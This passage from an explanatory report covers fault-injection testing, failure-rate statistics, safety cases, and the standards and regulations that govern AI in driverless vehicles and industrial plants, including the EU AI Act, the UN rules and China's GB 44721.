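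The figures also understate the effect of a fault when one occurs. If the software makes one random draw per run, with a 10% chance of injecting a fault, nine runs in ten contain no fault but still count as runs with fault injection. Across the five probabilities, only about 18% of the runs with a single draw contained a fault.

This causes a problem for the study's other main result, that fault injection reduced the average minimum distance to another vehicle from 8.62 to 7.02 metres. In the runs where the software decided once, the average reduction was 1.73 metres. If only 18.2% of those runs contained a fault, each of them would have had to lose:

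1.73/0.182 ≈ 9.5 metres

That is more than the 8.62 metres available. The reduction was also about as large at a fault probability of 1% as at 25%. So something other than the faults must have differed between the two sets of runs, perhaps the timing of the control loop when the injection software was active. Testers can check for this by adding runs with the injection software on and the fault probability set to zero. The collision results are more believable, because the odds of a collision didn't rise at fault probabilities of 1% and 5% but climbed to 8.5 times normal at 50%.

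Even so, we can't judge from the study how dangerous any real car is. The perception data came from the simulator's own record of the scene, with some error added, and the controller was deliberately simple. The simulated car crashed in about one of every 77 normal crossings, which is far too often for a real car to be allowed on the road.

### Faults on a vehicle's computer

A simulation on a desktop computer can miss delays that appear only on the vehicle's own hardware. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports tests in which a complete driving stack, with perception, planning and control, ran on a Jetson computer connected to a simulator. The testers delayed camera frames, and a frame counted as dropped if it arrived too late for the perception software to use. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the car completed its manoeuvre.

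| Manoeuvre | 1% of frames dropped | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6 | 99.6 | 97.9 | 94.2 |
| Sharp turn | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 88.8 |
| Overtaking | 97.1 | 87.5 | 73.8 | 54.6 |

A team that tested only vehicle following would have concluded that the stack tolerates lost frames well. When the testers flipped bits in the software, errors in perception did the least harm and errors in control did the most, because control output goes straight to the steering and brakes.

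*FaultGene* is a language model that writes such tests. About 89% of its tests for this stack compiled and ran, compared with 55% for a model without the extra training. The three manoeuvres ranked in the same order in its tests as in the hand-built ones, but its tests were too easy in the most dangerous case. With 10% of frames dropped, the car completed 62.3% of overtaking runs in its tests, compared with 54.6% in the hand-built ones. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that the model would cut a campaign of 1,000 runs and 20 fault types from 440 hours to 203, but they calculated this from assumed times and did not run the campaign. Setting up and running the tests takes 200 of the 203 hours, so writing tests faster can't save much more.

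### A minimum test list

The tests below are for a driverless shuttle or taxi service. The team needs to set a pass mark for each test in advance, based on the hazard's tolerance time.

| Failure | How to cause it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent wrong output | Delete a person from the detector's list for several seconds | A separate sensor stops the vehicle in time |
| False detection | Add a person who isn't there | The vehicle doesn't brake hard enough to throw passengers |
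| Late output | Delay it to just before, just after and well past the deadline | The fallback starts within the tolerance time |
| Missing output | Stop the detector's program | The planner doesn't treat silence as an empty road |
| Frozen output | Repeat the last list with new time stamps | A monitor notices that nothing is changing |
| Corrupted weights | Flip bits in memory while driving | A check finds the damage before a hazard develops |
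| Failed monitor | Stop its clock, then make it raise constant alarms | The vehicle neither drives on blindly nor stops in a dangerous place |
| Second fault | Disable a sensor while the vehicle is pulling over | The vehicle changes to a simpler fallback |
| Loss of network | Disconnect every car in the middle of a trip, then reconnect them together | Cars leave the traffic lane unaided, and the reconnection doesn't overload the servers |
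| Regional event | Cut traffic signals, mobile network and depot power at once | Routes for ambulances and fire engines stay clear |
| Overloaded support desk | Send ten times the normal number of requests, then leave them all unanswered | Cars stop waiting after a set time, and the emergency hotline still works |
| Restart | Restore the AI after its last command was wrong | It doesn't repeat the command |

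Testing a single car on a track can't show what happens in an event that affects a whole region. The operator can simulate the cars but should use the real server software and support staff, because the test also measures how quickly the staff work. Regulators have begun to include the network in track tests. A draft Beijing standard for closed test sites lists separate tests for minimal-risk manoeuvres and for the link between the car and the cloud.

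Failures can also happen at the same time. The 12 failures in the table form 66 pairs. Testers who can't try them all should start with pairs that share a cause on the dependency map, such as a network outage and an overloaded support desk.

In a hospital, the equivalent is to stop the alert software and the log-in server together during a supervised drill. A plant needs more caution, because a test on live equipment can cause an accident. CISA and its partner agencies recommend starting with simple tests on separate equipment, then using realistic hardware outside production, and only then testing in the working plant.

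### What failure-free hours can prove

Fault injection shows how a system responds to a failure, but not how often failures occur. For that, a developer can count failures in ordinary use. If the true rate is λ failures per hour and failures are independent, the chance of getting through n hours without one is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20/n ≈ 3/n

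After 3,000 hours without a failure, for example, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours.

Safety targets are far stricter than that. ISO 26262 gives a target of less than one random hardware failure per 100 million hours for level D, the rating given to the shuttle's worst hazards. To show such a rate by counting failures, a developer would need 300 million hours without one. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 50 hours a week, would take 600 weeks, or about 11 and a half years. If one failure occurred in that time, the developer would need about 474 million hours in total, or 18 years.

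A good system can also fail this test. A fleet with a true failure rate of exactly one per 100 million hours would have only a 5% chance of completing 300 million hours without a failure. Even a fleet with a tenth of that failure rate would have only a 74% chance.

The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. If the company updates its software every four weeks, the fleet drives only two million hours on each release. At best, that can show that the failure rate is below 1.5 per million hours, which is 150 times the target. Hours from earlier releases may still count if the update changed only the passenger display, but retraining can change every weight in the detector. Someone then has to argue, on grounds other than the number of hours, that the old evidence still applies.

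The test hours must also resemble future use, and somebody has to notice the failures. If staff notice only half of them, the true upper bound on the failure rate is twice the calculated one. Simulated hours are easy to accumulate, but they are evidence of performance on the road only to the extent that the simulator is realistic.

Driving hours also overstate the evidence about events that affect many vehicles at once. A fleet that drives 300 million hours in a city with one major blackout has been tested in only one blackout. Coping well with it would still be compatible with failing in up to 95% of blackouts.

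A developer can reduce the amount of testing needed by splitting the claim. Suppose the detector fails dangerously less than once in 10,000 hours, and the fallback fails in less than one in 10,000 of those cases. Multiplying these rates gives the target of one failure per 100 million hours. About 30,000 hours of driving without a dangerous detector failure would support the first rate, and about 30,000 injected failures, all handled by the fallback, would support the second. But multiplying the rates assumes that the failures are independent, and 30,000 easy tests provide little evidence about the hard cases.

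### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. For the shuttle, the main claim might be that wrong, late or missing detections won't cause more than a stated number of injuries. Part of the case could look like this:

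| Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard list is complete enough | STPA, accident reports, review by outsiders | Nobody can prove that nothing is missing |
| A timer detects a missing output within 0.1 seconds | Injected crashes and freezes | A frozen detector may keep sending messages |
| A distance sensor detects people whom the camera misses | Tests with people of different sizes, in different weather | Heavy rain may affect both |
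| The shuttle stops in time without throwing passengers | Braking tests with a full load | Worn tyres, wet leaves |

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain why such an argument needs more than test results. Engineers of critical systems have typically aimed for less than one failure in a billion demands. They can't test that many times, so they rely on a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning at present. They therefore prefer to surround the learned parts with simpler guards, as the Simplex architecture does, though they acknowledge that a car's guards often need machine learning too.

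The main weakness of a safety case is that the system's developer writes it and wants to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the design flaws behind the fire, and that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined the work.

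A reviewer of an AI system's safety case should therefore ask awkward questions:

- What test result would have made the developer delay the launch? If there is no answer, the tests had no pass mark.
- Which release produced the evidence, and what has changed since?
- Does the case cover every vehicle failing at once, or only one at a time?
- What do the "independent" channels share? The reviewer should look for common training images, power supplies, specifications and staff.
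- How would anyone find out about a wrong output that did no harm?
- How many tests did the team discard or repeat, and why?
- Which assumptions can fail after launch, who watches them, and who has the authority to stop the service?

The reviewer should also repeat the tests behind a few claims. An injected crash takes seconds to reproduce, and a surprising result casts doubt on the rest of the evidence.

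### Standards, laws and guidance

*Industrial systems.* IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions that depend on electronics and software. It sets four safety integrity levels, each with a range of permitted failure rates. Its second edition, from 2010, predates modern machine learning. It mentions AI mainly as a technique for correcting faults, and recommends against that use at the three stricter levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers some of what is missing. It classifies AI by how much it influences safety and by how far existing methods can show that it is safe, and it describes ways to supervise a learned component with a conventional one. As a technical report, it contains guidance but no requirements. Its successor, the three-part ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements.

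CISA's guidance, published on 3 December 2025, is also voluntary. It advises operators to test AI for delays, set thresholds at which control returns to a non-AI system, and add the AI's new failure states to their emergency procedures, including how to bypass it. It also recommends asking suppliers whether a product works without a constant internet connection. The guidance gives no numbers, so each plant has to work out its own tolerance times.

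ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in production road vehicles. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI components, with particular emphasis on training data. UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) requires a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle and lists topics the case must address, including lost communications and the people who support the vehicle. It does not set a minimum level of driving performance. Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

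Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions. The systems must also resist attacks such as data poisoning and be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. The article sets no explicit limit on delay.

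These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses the Act lists, such as safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027, and to set 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as many medical devices. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules.

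In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The two regulations are UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules would enter into force in late July 2026 but didn't distinguish between the two.

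The global regulation requires a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after launch, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The manufacturer must describe how the driving system responds to failures, for example by using a fallback or redundancy, or by removing some functions, according to a GlobalAutoRegs list of amendments. The same list uses the term "mitigated" rather than "minimal" risk condition for the state a vehicle reaches after a fallback. The system must be at least as safe as an attentive and competent human driver, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Each country still decides whether to allow driverless vehicles on its roads.

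China approved a mandatory standard, GB 44721—2026, on 30 July 2026 and plans for it to take effect on 1 July 2027, according to the industry ministry. It applies to passenger and goods vehicles with level 3 automation, where a driver must be ready to take over, and level 4. Like the UN rules, it uses the competent and attentive driver as its benchmark. Inspectors check the manufacturer's safety management and its safety file, and an independent laboratory then carries out confirmatory tests.

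In Xinhua's *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* (2026), Sun Hang, one of the standard's drafters, says that after a failure a level 3 vehicle should aim to stop at the roadside and a level 4 vehicle in a safe area, in both cases without obstructing traffic. Stopping in a live lane, as the cars did in Wuhan, would not meet that aim.

凤凰网科技 reported in July that the draft submitted for approval also required a vehicle to handle the situation with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. This clause doesn't appear in the ministry's summary of the final standard or in Sun's interview, so a manufacturer should check the published text before relying on the report. Even if the final standard omits the clause, a car that can't meet it would struggle to stop clear of traffic in a network failure.

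| Document | Wrong outputs | Late outputs | Missing outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, with TR 5469 | Limits on dangerous failures; supervision of the AI | Response time belongs in the specification | Fault detection and a safe state |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Main subject, including training data | Largely through ISO 26262's time intervals | Largely through ISO 26262 |
| UL 4600 | Developer must argue that the risk is acceptable | Same | Same, including lost communications |
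| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy; resistance to attacks | No explicit limit | Backup or fail-safe plans as an option |
| CISA guidance | Thresholds for returning to non-AI control | Tests for delay before use | Failsafe return to conventional or manual control |
| UN rules | As safe as a competent, attentive driver | Mainly left to the safety case | Manufacturer describes the fallback |
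| China's GB 44721 | Same benchmark, with standard test scenarios | Local handling of unstable communication, reported from the draft | Stop where the vehicle doesn't obstruct traffic |

These documents cover wrong outputs in the most detail and late outputs in the least. None gives a maximum delay for every system, and none reasonably could, because tolerance times differ so much. But they could require every developer to publish a tolerance time for each hazard and show test results against it.

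### Fixed requirements or the developer's own argument

Supporters of fixed requirements want every manufacturer to pass the same tests. Sun argues that China's standard sets a uniform baseline, holds manufacturers responsible, counters hype and gives consumers confidence. The ministry says the rules are easier to apply because they use standard test scenarios and are more detailed than the UN's. Fixed requirements can also reflect local roads. China's tests, for example, include electric bicycles.

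A fixed requirement is easy to check but can be met without removing the danger. For level 3 vehicles, the Chinese standard requires at least two indicators of whether the driver is fit to take over, such as closed eyes or a lowered head, and an assessment at least every 30 seconds. A laboratory can verify both, but a car at 110 km/h travels more than 900 metres in 30 seconds. If a manufacturer uses the full interval, the car could travel that far before the system detects that the driver has fallen asleep.

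One reason for developers to write their own safety arguments is that the systems vary. A shuttle on one fixed route and a robotaxi in a large city face different hazards, and the developer knows its own design best. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), describes the UN's approach as a structured argument from evidence in place of a single performance threshold. Japan's representative told the UN forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Bloomfield and Rushby reject the idea that assurance slows development. The approach also allows for methods invented after the rules were written.

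Its critics can point to the Nimrod, and to how hard it is to find regulators with the skill and time to challenge a long technical argument from a company that knows far more about the system. But industry can influence fixed rules too. According to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, the organisations that drafted the Chinese standard include 18 vehicle manufacturers and a subsidiary of Baidu, whose cars stopped in Wuhan.

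The two approaches are already converging in practice. China's inspectors both review a safety file and run tests, and the UN rules include both track tests and a safety case. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* welcomes the UN rules but describes them as the start of an evolving framework, not as final proof that the technology is safe.

Fixed tests work best for failures that people already know about and can easily stage. A regulator can cut a car's connection, leave its requests for help unanswered and see whether it moves out of the way, and no developer should be able to avoid that test by argument. But a standard set of scenarios would be unlikely to include the Cruise collision, in which another car threw a pedestrian under the front of the Cruise vehicle. A reviewer might still have found the weakness by asking how the car could determine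 that pulling over was safe when its perception had just failed.
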